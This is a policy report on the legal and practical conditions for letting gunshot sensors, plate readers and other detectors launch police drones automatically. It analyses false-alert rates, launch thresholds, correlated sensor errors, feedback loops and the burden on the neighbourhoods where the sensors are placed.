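# Legal and ethical conditions for letting sensor networks send out drones and other autonomous vehicles automatically

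## How a sensor alert sends out a drone or vehicle

Fixed sensors monitor many public places. Microphones pick up gunfire, roadside cameras record licence plates, and hilltop cameras scan for smoke. For most of their history, these devices reported to a person, who decided whether to send anybody. Software can now use the report to launch a drone from a rooftop dock or send out a driverless vehicle. Engineers call it cueing, or "tip and cue", when one sensor's report directs another sensor or a mobile machine. Tasking means giving the machine its job, such as flying to a street corner and filming it.

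Most of the practical experience comes from police "drone as first responder" (DFR) programmes, which keep drones at fixed sites and send them to incidents, often ahead of officers. Chula Vista, California, began the first such programme in 2018 and has since flown more than 25,000 missions, according to the trade news site DroneXL (2026). These programmes developed around emergency phone calls from people who saw or heard something and can answer questions, but a sensor alert often comes without any such witness.

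### The chain from detection to action

The process begins with detection, when several microphones pick up a bang or a camera records a license plate. Software then classifies the event, labeling the bang as gunfire or something else, or checking the plate against a list of wanted vehicles. Some gunshot-detection vendors have their own staff review the recording at this point, which gives a person the first chance to stop the process. The system then issues an alert, a report that something of interest has happened at a given place and time.

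An alert contains little information. Flock Safety, an American company that sells plate readers, gunshot sensors and drones, describes a plate alert as a set of GPS coordinates and an image of the vehicle. A gunshot alert has a location but no picture, so whoever acts on it starts without a description of a shooter, a victim or a car. An alert is false if the event never happened, and unconfirmed if officers search and find no evidence either way. A system's precision is the share of its alerts that are true.

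In most departments, a person then decides whether to send the drone. CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a brief from a technology-testing centre funded by the US Justice Department, describes staff who monitor incoming calls and check the weather, the kind of incident, whether the address is within range, and whether another call needs the drone more. In Brookhaven, Georgia, an operator listens to the live 911 call, runs through a mental checklist and asks a pilot on a rooftop to launch. An automatic link needs a substitute for that checklist. Software can easily compare a wind reading with a limit or an address with a map, but a sensor alert doesn't include a caller's voice for it to assess.

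At launch, the flight software receives the coordinates and the drone leaves its dock. The process may still be under human supervision, meaning that someone watches the automated action and can stop it but need not approve it first. On arrival, the drone streams live video to dispatchers, to officers on their way, and to the department's crime centre, a room where analysts bring together feeds from cameras and sensors. The pilot can take over the controls to zoom in, according to Flock Safety's *Law Enforcement Drones* (2025). When a gunshot alert comes without a caller, the video may be the first view of the scene for anyone involved in the response. CJTTEC gives the example that video may reveal that a reported gun is a phone or a cigarette lighter.

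The last step is the follow-on action, which is whatever people or machines do because of the tasking, such as tracking, stopping or searching someone, or using force. In police programmes, officers still make these decisions, but they do so already knowing about the alert and with pictures they have only because of it.

### Who flies the drone and who decides to send it

CJTTEC lists three ways of launching a drone from a fixed site. In an on-site manual launch, a pilot stationed there physically launches the drone and flies it to the incident. In a remote manual launch, a pilot launches and steers it from a distant control room. In an autonomous launch, the drone takes off and flies to the incident with "minimal human intervention", usually after an external sensor such as a gunshot detector triggers it.

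The list is a good guide to equipment, but it doesn't separate who steers the drone from who decided to send it, a distinction that a city attorney or a police chief needs. In New York, police deploy drones remotely from station houses, and the drones then fly autonomously to priority calls, including gunshot alerts, according to Fernández in *Called 911?*. Nobody steers on the way, so the flight doesn't fit the second mode, and if an officer chose to send the drone, it doesn't fit the third either.

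A launch is automatic if an alert starts it and no person decides on that particular launch. It is approved if a person authorises it after seeing the alert, even if software does all of the flying. The difference is whether anyone could have refused the launch before the drone left the dock. The phrase "autonomous drone", used in most marketing, can refer to either kind.

### What existing links do

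Pueblo, Colorado, is the clearest case of a city that has linked sensors to drones but still has a person decide whether to launch. Its police use ShotSpotter, a network of gunshot microphones from SoundThinking, with drones made by BRINC. SoundThinking's *How Pueblo PD Uses ShotSpotter and BRINC Drone Integration* presents automatic deployment as the goal once the link is fully operational. The company acknowledges that Pueblo does not currently launch drones without approval. In September 2026, SoundThinking (2026) still described a crime centre that evaluates gunshot incidents and "manually deploys" drones when appropriate.

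SoundThinking's reasons for holding back are wind and other weather, other missions in the area, and whether the alert falls within drone coverage. Software could check all of these, since they concern whether the drone can fly rather than whether the gunfire was real. If they are the only reasons to require human approval, better software would remove the need for it, and Pueblo could start launching drones automatically without anyone having asked how far to trust the alerts.

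That would matter in Pueblo, because most alerts there come without a 911 call. Over two years the city logged 3,383 alerts, and people called 911 about only 608 of the incidents. SoundThinking offers the gap as evidence that its microphones detect gunfire nobody reports. Some of the gap surely is unreported gunfire, but false alerts would also produce no calls, and the count can't separate the two. Launching a drone on every alert would have meant between four and five flights a day.

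In a brochure for the same kind of link, SoundThinking (2025) tells buyers that when an alert comes in "the drone automatically launches" and often arrives within one to three minutes. The product may be able to do this, but Pueblo, the company's own showcase, does not use it that way.

Of these police programmes, Montevideo's is the most likely to launch drones automatically on a gunshot alert. *Uruguay's Ministry of Interior speeds critical incident response* (Ghosh, 2026) announced the citywide programme in June 2026. It connects the ShotSpotter network, active there since 2023, to drones in docking stations across the city. Ghosh, a marketing manager at FlytBase, the company whose software runs the flights, writes of "automated drone dispatch". DroneDJ's *Hear a gunshot?*, a trade report on the announcement, says a nearby drone "can be dispatched automatically". Neither account makes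 clear whether an officer in the command centre approves each launch, so a city considering a similar programme should first ask the ministry.

Flock has described its drone launches both as automatic and as requiring a pilot's action. When it announced a partnership with the drone firm Aerodome, which it later bought, Flock Safety (2024) promised "automated triggers" from its plate readers and audio sensors, with Scottsdale, Arizona, as the first city. A year later, the company described a process in which a plate reader finds a listed vehicle, the system prepares the flight, and a pilot sends the drone with a click. In April 2026, Flock Safety's *Best Public Safety Drones for Smarter, Safer Emergency Response* (2026) described drones launching on alerts "without waiting for human intervention". The product may well support both settings, in which case the contract and the department's policy,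 not Flock's marketing, determine which one a city gets.

When Flock's customers specify who launches a drone, it is a person. In Castle Rock, Colorado, an officer in the crime centre can send the drone when a camera spots a stolen car's plate, CBS News reported. In South Bend, Indiana, analysts decide whether to send one after a 911 call comes in, according to WVPE's *South Bend police launch Flock drone as first responder program* (2026). For Fort Worth, Texas, Flock Safety's *Fort Worth Police Launch Flock Drone as First Responder Program* (2026) lists 911 calls, plate-reader alerts and gunshot detections as permitted grounds for a launch, but does not specify who acts on them.

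Fort Worth's published results don't help much with sensor alerts either, because every flight answered a 911 call. Tom's Hardware's *Flock drones with cameras deployed as first responders in some US cities* reports that during a two-month pilot, the drone went to 162 emergency calls, took 112 seconds on average, arrived first at 76 of them and let police clear 11 without sending an officer. These results show that a docked drone is fast, but they don't measure how often it would find anything after a sensor alert, so a department shouldn't use them to justify sending drones to those alerts.

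Dallas police want dispatchers to launch a drone after a gunshot alert and then use plate readers to follow any vehicle involved. The city had not yet integrated these systems when FOX 4 covered the plan in *Dallas police hope to fight random gunfire with drone technology*.

CJTTEC describes a trial in Miami Beach in which drones launch without a pilot's input to back up officers during traffic stops. The officer's body-worn camera broadcasts its GPS position, the drone software picks up the signal, and a drone takes off, flies to the officer and begins filming. The department still flew most of its missions manually when CJTTEC wrote. An officer requests each of these automatic launches, rather than an unattended sensor triggering them. The signal could still give the wrong location, but it is much less likely to be a false alarm, so the trial is weak precedent for launching a drone on a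 microphone alert alone.

A system for wildfire monitoring removes people from the decision more completely, though so far only in computer simulation. *A Risk-Aware UAV-Edge Service Framework for Wildfire Monitoring and Emergency Response* (Huang, Wang and Buyya, 2026) describes drones that patrol a forest and collect data from ground sensors. When a sensor registers abnormal readings, the software treats its request as urgent and diverts the drone with the shortest total distance from drone to sensor and from sensor to the nearest data-processing station. The second distance is the same for every drone, so the software always picks the closest one. That drone collects the sensor's data, carries it to a station with spare computing capacity, and rejoins its patrol at the nearest point. If several alerts arrive together, the software gives priority to the sensor with the most past fires.

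Huang and colleagues simulated 200 sensors over 100 square kilometres and introduced five emergencies. The average response took 233 seconds, compared with 323 seconds without the diversion rule and a target of 300, and the ordinary patrols barely slowed. All the test events were emergencies, so the results don't show how a run of false alerts would affect the patrols. Launch is not always the right point to regulate, because these drones are already in the air when an alert arrives and the only decision left to approve is the change of course.

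### How many agencies could do this

The best count of American police and fire agencies that could run such programmes comes from federal records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained under freedom-of-information law and published in *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country* (Lipton, 2026). Between April 2025 and February 2026, more than 1,000 public safety agencies received waivers from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly drones beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where the responsible person cannot see the drone directly. The FAA had granted 976 waivers in the previous seven years. Adding the two figures does not give the number of departments, because an agency that gets the new waiver can retire an old one.

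A waiver lets a pilot fly a drone across town from a desk, but it doesn't show that the pilot has stopped deciding when to fly. The records therefore don't fully support EFF's reading of the rush for waivers as a shift from human-operated surveillance to autonomous drones. The fast-track waiver assumes one remote pilot for each drone, as DroneXL points out, and some waiver holders have not started a programme.

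Counts of working programmes are much rougher. CJTTEC put them at several dozen, out of an estimated 1,700 agencies that use drones in some way, but said nobody knew the exact number. By February 2026 Flock alone had DFR contracts with 85 police departments, according to Law360's *Are New Police Drone Programs A Big Help Or Big Brother?*. Axon, another supplier, has told its shareholders that a DFR mission starts about every 30 seconds in the United States, which would be nearly 2,900 a day. None of these figures separates automatic launches from approved ones. Going by the American programmes described above, automatic launches on an unattended sensor's alert are still rare. But much of the equipment is in place, and some cities may need to do little more than change settings to allow them.

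### The firework case

Suppose a city lets alerts from its gunshot microphones launch drones automatically. One night somebody sets off fireworks, and the software labels the bangs as gunfire and issues an alert with a location. Nobody has called 911. Two minutes after leaving its dock, a drone is filming two people running down an alley. They could be running from fireworks, running from gunfire, or running after firing a gun, and from 200 feet up at night these look much the same. An analyst tells the nearest patrol car that two people are fleeing a shooting, and officers stop them. No one chose to send the drone, and everyone who acted afterwards had some reason for acting. The case raises the questions of how often the city should have expected this to happen, whether the flight and the filming were lawful, whether an alert and some running could justify the stop, and who is accountable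 to the two people. It also raises the question of whether an analyst who had to approve the launch, with only the same alert to look at, would have prevented it.

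## Estimating how often the system will respond to nothing

Before buying drones, a city can estimate how often they will fly to fireworks. The estimate depends on the neighbourhood as much as on the microphones. It uses the detector's sensitivity (the share of real gunshots that set off an alert), its false-alarm rate (the share of other loud sounds that set off an alert), and the neighbourhood's base rate (the share of all its loud sounds that are gunshots).

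### Why rare events produce mostly false alerts

Suppose the microphones in one district pick up 10,000 loud sounds in a month, and 100 of them are gunshots. With a sensitivity of 95%, the system issues 95 true alerts. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, the other 9,900 sounds produce 198 false ones. Precision is 95 out of 293, or about 32%. The general formula is:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

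This imaginary system classifies 9,797 of the 10,000 sounds correctly, so a salesman could truthfully call it 98% accurate, even though two out of three drones it launched would find no shooting. SoundThinking has claimed a 97% accuracy rate for ShotSpotter's detections and said an analytics firm verified it, according to Security Management's *NYPD Officers Spent Thousands of Hours Responding to Unconfirmed Gunshot Detect Alerts*. Before using such a figure to plan flights, a buyer should ask what it is a percentage of and who reports the errors.

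If the district's system detected every gunshot, its precision (the share of alerts that are real gunshots) would rise only to 34%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.5% would raise it to 66%.

Precision also falls as a city gets safer. The New York City Police Department (NYPD, 2026) recorded 59 shooting incidents in July 2026, down from 243 in July 2020. If gunshots in the example fell by the same proportion, from 100 to 24, and the other noises stayed the same, precision would drop to about 10%. Total gunfire may not have fallen as steeply as shooting incidents. So a link that a city approved based on one year's figures can become less precise even if the equipment doesn't change.

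Holidays have a similar effect. Brooklyn Defender Services, a public defenders' office, obtained nine years of police records on New York's alerts and found that alerts rise by 200–250% around July 4 and by 175–375% around New Year's Eve, while the share that is confirmed drops. The firework case is therefore most likely on nights when many people are on the streets and a drone could film them, which an annual average will not show.

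### What New York police found at the scene

The *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in June 2024 by the city's Comptroller, its elected financial watchdog, compared ShotSpotter alerts with what officers found at the scene. An alert counted as confirmed if police recovered a gun, ballistic evidence or video, found a witness or a victim, made an arrest on the spot, or had a 911 call reporting a shooting. In June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 (13%), attributed 47 (5%) to something else, such as firecrackers, and could not confirm the remaining 771 (82%).

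If every one of those alerts had launched a drone, New York would have made about 31 flights a day, 27 of them to places where no shooting was confirmed.

June was not unusual. The auditors first checked July 2022, which they chose because it had the worst score under the contract, and September 2022. The confirmed shares were 20% and 17%. In the first half of 2023, they found shares between 8% and 13%. They did not pick the months at random and caution against projecting from them, but the longer police record is similar. Brooklyn Defender Services counted 75,266 alerts between 2015 and 2024, of which police had confirmed 16.57%. The office has an interest in the result because it defends people prosecuted with the help of these alerts, but the police made the classifications.

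All of these alerts had already passed a human check. According to a policy the NYPD (2026) issued in February, at least three sensors must detect a sound before SoundThinking's analysts review it, and the analysts dismiss most detections. Three sensors that detect the same firework do not provide independent evidence of a gunshot. In June 2023, an average of 43 seconds passed between the sound and the alert. A city that saved that time by launching drones on the software's classification alone should expect lower precision than New York's.

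New York's contract with SoundThinking did not measure any of this. It set a 90% target for a score calculated as follows:

score = alerts issued ÷ (alerts issued + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed as other noise)

A false alert counts as an alert issued, so it raises the score. In July 2022, Manhattan had 95 alerts, 7 missed shootings and 11 wrongly dismissed ones, which gives 84%. Another 67 false alerts would have brought the borough up to target. SoundThinking owed the city a credit when a borough missed the target in two months of a quarter, but owed nothing for false alerts. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) calls this a "significant incentive to over-report", though the auditors did not accuse the company of padding its alerts. Lander told Smart Cities Dive that he wanted any renewal to cut the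 fee when the system produced too many false positives. A city that adds automatic launch to a contract like New York's would in effect reward its vendor for needless flights.

### How many unconfirmed alerts were real

The police and SoundThinking both reject the 13% figure as a measure of accuracy, and they are right that an unconfirmed alert need not be false. Witnesses leave, victims who were breaking the law themselves keep quiet, and some shooters pick up their casings. *ShotSpotter Fires Back*, a reply to the Brooklyn defenders by Chittum, a SoundThinking executive, adds that about 10% of the guns Boston police seize are revolvers, which don't eject casings. The NYPD told the auditors that later investigation may confirm an alert that officers could not, but it doesn't track how often that happens. In Route Fifty's *What cities should know about ShotSpotter technology* (2024), researchers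 who had studied Kansas City and Chicago also gave revolvers and uncooperative victims as reasons police find nothing, but they considered false alerts "one viable explanation" too.

The reply makes a very large difference to the estimate. The table recalculates June 2023 for different assumptions about the 771 unconfirmed alerts.

| Share of unconfirmed alerts that were real gunfire | Precision | Needless flights per day |
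|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13% | 27.3 |
| 25% | 33% | 20.8 |
| 50% | 54% | 14.4 |
| 75% | 74% | 8.0 |
| 100% | 95% | 1.6 |

The bottom row is hard to believe. For it to be right, there must have been 893 real shootings in the month, and officers must have found no evidence of any kind at six out of seven, despite arriving within four minutes of the alert on average. Revolvers, which don't eject casings, and shooters who pick up their casings can't plausibly account for that many. The top row isn't reliable even as a lower limit, because a 911 call was enough to confirm an alert, and callers also mistake fireworks for gunfire.

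Records from Fayetteville, North Carolina, help narrow the range because they separate alerts that came with a 911 call from alerts that came from the sensors alone. Gettleman and Kendall (2025), in *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation*, studied the system's first 18 months at the city's request. They used a generous standard, counting an alert as confirmed if officers recorded any one supporting item, such as a casing, property damage, a witness, a victim, an arrest or a case report. Police confirmed 67% of the alerts that came with a 911 call, but only 24% of the sensor-only alerts (183 of 771; New York's total is also 771, by coincidence).

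Most alerts accompanied by a call are probably real, so the 67% gives some idea of how often officers find evidence after real gunfire. If unreported gunfire left evidence just as often, about 35% of sensor-only alerts would be true. The same calculation using only casings, which police found after 53% of alerts with a call and 17% of those without, gives 31%. Both results may be too low, because residents called about 31% of the alerts for multiple gunshots but only 12% of those for a single shot, and multiple shots leave more evidence. Gettleman and Kendall do not make this calculation, and they warn that their data can't distinguish false alerts from real gunfire that left no trace. A city without local figures could still use it as a starting point and plan for more than half of its sensor-only flights to be needless.

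A stricter definition of success produces a far smaller number. Gettleman and Kendall found that 10 of 685 sensor-only alerts, or 1.5%, matched a case in the city's public data on crimes against persons. The figure for ordinary 911 calls about gunfire was 5.8%, so most reports from human witnesses also fail this test. Under a looser test, 18% of responses to each received an incident number. This equal rate supports SoundThinking's case, since few people would object to sending a drone to a 911 call about gunfire.

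The Detroit figures depend even more on the definition. The Conversation (2026) interviewed two members of a research team that had obtained police records on 5,853 alerts from the city's first deployment, which began in 2021. Two alerts led to an arrest, and 798 (13.6%) led to a recovered firearm. The researchers reject arrest rates as a measure of success, because what matters is what the arrests were for and whether they reduced gun violence. Arrests are also a poor measure of precision, since a shooter can get away after a correct alert. SoundThinking's *The Real Math Behind Detroit's Gunshot Detection Debate* credits the system with 373 arrests in 2024, and Detroit's police chief has given both 78 and 256 for 2025. These later figures cover a larger area, so they don't strictly contradict the researchers' count of two, but the increase still needs explaining.

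Detroit's firearm figure is also puzzling, because police recovered a gun after only about 1% of sensor-only alerts in Fayetteville and under 1% of all alerts in New York. Such a wide gap between Detroit and the other two cities may have more to do with how departments fill in their forms than with how well their microphones work. Another study of Detroit, *The Trade-Offs of Gunshot Detection Technology*, defines success by crime rates, emergency call volume, response times and solved cases. These are reasonable goals for a city, but they don't measure how often a drone would have found an empty street. Fayetteville's "any evidence at all" is the most useful of these definitions for that purpose, provided the department records false alerts separately from unconfirmed ones.

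### How likely an event must be to justify a launch

A launch can be wise even when the system's precision is low. In its formal reply to the Comptroller, SoundThinking (2024) objected that the audit "measures the wrong thing", because what matters most is whether police learn of gunfire in time to save lives. Fire brigades respond to many false alarms for the same reason.

Let p be the probability that the alert is true, B the benefit of a flight to a real event, and C the cost of a needless one. Launching gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. Leaving the drone in its dock gains and loses nothing. Launching is therefore worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

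p > C ÷ (B + C)

If the benefit of a useful flight is nine times the loss from a needless one, the city should launch on any alert with better than a 10% chance of being true. If the two are equal, the chance must be better than 50%. At New York's 13%, launching is justified only if the benefit is nearly seven times the loss, and at the 32% in the worked example, a little over two times. SoundThinking could accept the Comptroller's figure and still defend automatic launch, but it would have to defend the ratio of nearly seven to one.

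The probability in the formula is for the particular alert, so a city shouldn't just use the system's average. In Fayetteville, officers responding to sensor-only alerts found casings after 23% of those labelled as multiple gunshots, 11% of those labelled as a single gunshot, and 8% of those labelled "probable gunfire". More than half of the sensor-only alerts were for a single gunshot. Gettleman and Kendall suggest giving single-gunshot and "probable gunfire" alerts lower priority if nobody has called 911. A system that sends drones automatically could apply the same distinction by launching immediately for multiple gunshots and waiting for a 911 call for the other two types of alert.

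B is easy to overstate because it includes only what the drone adds to what would have happened anyway. If a resident calls 911 a minute after the alert, the alert gives the drone only a minute's head start. New York had 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023, and nobody called 911 about 33 of them, or about one a day. SoundThinking argues that 60–90% of gunfire goes unreported, which would make B much larger, though false alerts may inflate that range, as they may in Pueblo. Many real events will also have nobody to rescue. Fayetteville police identified a victim after 0.5% of sensor-only alerts, compared with 12% of alerts that came with a call. A drone might still film a fleeing car, which has some value, but less than saving a life.

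Departments are more likely to understate C, because they notice the costs of batteries and maintenance but overlook that a drone on its way to fireworks can't go to a car crash. Topper and Ferrazares (2023) found that sending Chicago patrol cars to about 70 alerts a day delayed the response to 911 emergencies. Drones might reduce such delays if a look from the air let police skip the trip. New York officers spent an average of 32 minutes on each unconfirmed alert, so the saving could be large. But a camera at 200 feet is unlikely to find a shell casing in the dark, and the drone saves no officer time if the department sends a patrol car anyway.

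The rest of C is harm to the public, which the police budget doesn't include. Residents come home to find a drone over their yard, and the two runners in the firework case are stopped by officers who believe they are fleeing a shooting. Chicago's Inspector General has reported that frequent alerts in an area influence how police treat people there. A threshold set without counting these harms will be too low.

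### Trading false alerts for missed events

A vendor can usually reduce false alerts by requiring more evidence before the system issues one, but the system will then miss some real events. The number of real events missed for each false alert avoided varies a great deal. Lin (2026), in *Wireless Networks That See*, measured this trade-off for a different kind of sensor, a mobile-phone mast that detects drones from the echoes of its own radio signals. Buildings also reflect the signals, so the receiver registers drones that aren't there. Lin simulated 1,024 scenes with five drones each, then added seven checks, such as whether an echo seemed to come from a single direction and whether its motion stayed consistent over time.

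The checks cut the average number of false outputs per scene from 30.671 to 0.303, while the share of drones detected fell from 97.52% to 94.41%. Precision rose from about 14% to 94%. The system avoided about 195 false outputs for each additional drone it missed. A city facing that choice should add the checks unless it thinks one missed event is worse than 195 needless flights.

The same seven checks achieved a worse trade-off in a simulation built on a map of San Francisco, where radio waves bounced off the shapes of real buildings. They cut false outputs from 8.742 to 1.904 per scene but lowered detection from 84.20% to 80.59%, removing about 38 false outputs for each additional miss. Precision rose from roughly 32% to 68%. A buyer who had seen only the first simulation would have expected far better results, which is a good reason to insist on a trial in the streets where the system will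 operate.

Better evidence can increase detections and reduce false alarms at the same time. When Lin split one mast's transmitting power among three masts and compared their observations, the system detected 96.80% of the drones in the first simulation and produced five false outputs in all 1,024 scenes. Echoes from a shared wall can still cause errors at several masts at once, but the same principle applies to gunshot detection. A 911 call or a street camera gives the city new information about a bang, while a stricter microphone setting only changes how the city uses the information it already has. We can't tell from Lin's results how much a gunshot system would improve, because its sensors and sources of error are different.

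### Who lives under the needless flights

All the needless flights happen where the sensors are, but the calculation so far has weighed benefits and drawbacks for the city as a whole. New York's system covers about 90 square miles. If its June 2023 alerts had sent out drones, each covered square mile would have had a flight with no confirmed shooting about every three days, and the rest of the city would have had none. Fayetteville's three small zones would have had such flights at nearly the same rate, counting only those prompted by sensors alone.

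Brooklyn Defender Services calculates that Black residents make up 20% of New York's population but 33% of the people in the covered areas. It also calculates that Black New Yorkers live in precincts with 93% more unconfirmed alerts than the citywide average, while white and Asian New Yorkers live in precincts with 50% fewer. Campaign Zero's *ShotSpotter Disproportionately Impacts Black and Native Communities in Minneapolis* cites a WIRED investigation that found that, nationwide, nearly 70% of people living in a neighbourhood with at least one SoundThinking sensor are Black or Latino.

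The case for this placement is that shootings are concentrated too. The Comptroller's auditors compared the sensor zones with police data and found that the first zones were in Brooklyn and the Bronx, which had 614 and 446 confirmed shootings in 2014, more than any other borough. The match was close enough to support the police's account of how they chose the zones, although five precincts with high numbers of shootings were left out until 2016 or later, for reasons the auditors couldn't establish. *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate*, a defence of the technology by the Manhattan Institute think tank, rejects the charge that the sensors are a racist scheme to watch minority communities.

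Base rates are also a reason to concentrate sensors where gunfire is more common. If the city moved the microphones in the worked example to a district with 20 gunshots among its 10,000 loud sounds, precision would fall from 32% to 9%. Spreading sensors evenly would make the burden more equal mainly by adding needless flights elsewhere. Brooklyn Defender Services opposes that remedy for this reason and wants the city to drop the system altogether.

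Yet a district with a lot of gunfire can have the highest precision in the city and still have the most needless flights, because it has the most alerts. Its residents have the most to gain from a fast response and the most to lose from being filmed and stopped, and they may weigh the two differently than a police chief would. A city could tell them how many needless flights to expect over their streets each month and consult them before setting the threshold. It should also choose sensor sites by confirmed shootings, as New York says it did. If it counts unconfirmed alerts as gunfire when deciding where to expand, false alerts from fireworks will count in favor of installing more microphones nearby.

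## Finding the ways one false detection can spread

Most false alerts end when a drone or an officer finds an empty street. A false alert spreads when someone who receives it treats it as fact and adds something that seems to support it. In the firework case, the analyst combined a gunshot alert and a video of two people running into a report of people fleeing a shooting. The officers in the patrol car took that to mean a shooting with witnesses. A city can look for five ways this can happen before it connects a sensor to a drone.

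### Sensors that share an error

Two alerts are stronger evidence than one only if one could be wrong without the other. An alert's strength as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the alert is when the event is real than when it isn't. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a shooting has just happened on a given block, or odds of 1 to 99. An alert with a likelihood ratio of 10 changes the odds to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. A second, independent alert of the same strength changes them to 100 to 99, or about 50%. But if anything that sets off the first sensor, whether a gunshot or a firework, also sets off the second, the second alert adds no evidence and the probability stays at about 9%.

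Most pairs of sensors are somewhere in between. The general rule is:

odds after both alerts = odds before × R₁ × R₂

R₁ and R₂ are the likelihood ratios of the first and second alerts, with R₂ calculated only for cases in which the first sensor has gone off. Suppose each sensor detects 90% of gunshots and mistakes 9% of other sounds for gunfire, which gives a ratio of 10. In the table, the second sensor also detects 90% of the gunshots the first one detected, but how often it repeats the first one's false alarms varies.

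| Chance that a sound that fooled the first sensor also fools the second | R₂ | Probability that the event is real |
|---|---|---|
| 9% (independent) | 10 | 50% |
| 25% | 3.6 | 27% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 15% |
| 90% | 1 | 9% |

Microphones within earshot of the same firework probably belong near the bottom of the table, however many of them the vendor requires to agree.

Repeated alerts from one site can share a cause too. Between March and May 2025, a European Union research centre at Ispra in Italy reported 21 drone flights over its grounds, and Milan prosecutors opened an espionage investigation. ThePrint reported that the prosecutors concluded there had been no drone. A mobile-phone signal booster in a nearby home had been interfering with the centre's security system. Anyone who treated the 21 alerts as independent would have been practically certain of a drone by the fourth or fifth alert.

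Lin (2026), in *When Weak Reports Matter*, simulated how a false detection can spread when several radio masts are used to search for drones. The signal bounces off a large flat wall on the way to the drone and again on the way back, so the echo seems to come from a second drone behind the wall. This mirror image has the same position in every mast's data, so the reports agree. In one scene, reports from two masts confirmed a drone about a metre from the mirror image and 150 metres from the real drone. Each report had passed every check at its own mast.

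Lin tested whether reflections were to blame using eight simulated scenes containing 40 drones. The system had found 24 of the drones and reported 25 false positions that matched none. When Lin removed the drones' reflections from the simulation, all 25 false positions disappeared and the system found 32 drones. Requiring a third mast to support any confirmation based partly on weak echoes cut the false positions from 25 to nine. In a larger test, however, the same rule threw out most of the real drones that those confirmations had added. Requiring agreement from more sensors of the same kind to remove a shared error can therefore also discard many real detections.

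Lin also proves how much the rate of joint errors can depend on an unknown connection between sensors. If two sensors are each wrong 9% of the time, they may both be wrong at once between 0% and 9% of the time. If their errors were independent, the figure would be about 0.8%, so a buyer who assumes independence could underestimate joint errors by a factor of about eleven.

A city can check for this in its own logs. If two sensors are both wrong about the same sounds much more often than you would expect from their separate error rates, their errors share a cause. The remedy is a second source that would fail for different reasons, such as a camera that records a muzzle flash or a caller who saw a gun rather than only hearing a bang.

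### A drone told what to look for

An alert determines where the drone goes and what the analyst expects to see, and both make the video weaker evidence than it looks. If people run from 60% of real shootings and 30% of fireworks, a video of people running has a likelihood ratio of 2. It raises the probability of a shooting from 35%, the rough estimate for sensor-only alerts in Fayetteville, to 52%. But an analyst who expects a shooting may also count people who walk quickly or get into a car. If that analyst would report "people fleeing" after 90% of shootings and 75% of fireworks, the ratio is only 1.2 and the probability 39%, though officers would hear the same words over the radio.

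Drone sightings in Europe provide some field evidence. The Dutch newspaper Trouw examined incidents reported during a period of alarm about Russian drones. At least 14 reports were of ordinary aircraft, helicopters, ships or stars, according to The Moscow Times' *Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia* (2025). Trouw blamed heightened public and media sensitivity and the difficulty of identifying a drone by eye. Separating these two explanations would require a comparison group of people who had no reason to expect drones, which these reports lack.

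Software can produce a similar effect without any expectations. In Lin's simulation, a strong echo at one mast could trigger a check for weak echoes from the same place at the other masts, which would normally have rejected them. In scenes with three reflecting walls, this step found 24 more of the 160 drones but added 65 positions that matched no drone. In scenes where some masts received a faded signal, it found 13 more and added no false positions. Accepting weaker evidence where the first report points is a good policy if the second source makes different errors, but if it makes the same ones, the system lowers its standard of proof where the first error occurred.

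A department should be suspicious if its analysts confirm far more alerts from video than officers confirm on the ground. It can test the analysts by mixing recordings of ordinary evenings into their work and counting how many they describe as suspicious. It should also decide in advance what counts as confirmation, such as a visible weapon or an injured person, and what counts against it, such as people nearby carrying on with a barbecue. Ideally, someone who doesn't know why the drone was sent would describe the video before the analyst interprets it. This takes staff time, so a small department might do it only when officers are about to stop somebody.

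### A drone that sets off the next alert

In December 2018, reports of a drone near the runway closed London's Gatwick Airport and left more than 100,000 people stranded or delayed. Sussex Police sent up its own drones to look for it. Giles York, the force's chief, later conceded on BBC radio that these drones could have caused "some level of confusion", as TheJournal.ie's *Some drone sightings at Gatwick may have been of police drones* reported.

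York was still "absolutely certain" that an intruding drone had flown throughout the closure. He said police had corroborated 115 reports, 92 of them from credible people. But a credible witness can correctly report seeing a drone without knowing whose it is, so comparing each sighting with the flight logs of the police drones would be a better test than counting witnesses. When York spoke, police had searched up to 26 possible launch sites without finding the drone, and had arrested two people whom they later cleared.

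Something similar may have happened in the United States in 2024, after weeks of reported drone sightings over New Jersey. Federal agencies concluded in a joint statement, which Good Morning America quoted, that people had been seeing commercial, hobby and police drones, along with aeroplanes, helicopters and stars. This confirms that the public reports police drones as mysterious ones, but it doesn't establish that the search produced new sightings, because police fly drones for many reasons.

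At Gatwick, people decided when to send up another drone. An automatic link could repeat the cycle by itself. If each launch causes r further alerts on average, and each of those causes a launch, then one false alert leads to this many launches on average:

total launches = 1 ÷ (1 − r), if r is less than 1

The total is two when r is 0.5 and ten when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the cycle may continue until the city runs out of drones.

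Gunshot microphones are unlikely to mistake a drone for gunfire, so the firework case is fairly safe from this loop. The risk is much greater for radars that search for drones, or for a system that launches a drone whenever a resident reports seeing one. Alerts along a drone's route a few minutes after take-off are the warning sign. To prevent the loop, the city can share every police drone's position with the detection software and the dispatchers, so they can label matching detections as the city's own. They shouldn't delete those detections, because a real intruder might be flying near the police drone.

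### Alerts that use up officers and drones

Responding to alerts can also delay help for people unconnected to them. The best evidence comes from Chicago, which introduced ShotSpotter in 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018. Topper and Ferrazares (2024), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, used the different starting dates as a natural experiment. They compared how 911 response times changed when a district received the sensors with changes over the same period in districts that didn't have them. The comparison used data from 2016 to 2022 and controlled for the date, the hour, the type of call and lasting differences between districts.

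For the most urgent calls, dispatchers took about a minute (23%) longer to find a free officer, and officers took about two minutes (13%) longer to arrive. The chance that a call ended in an arrest, about 3% at baseline, fell by 9%, or nearly three fewer arrests per 1,000 calls. All of that drop came from calls unrelated to guns.

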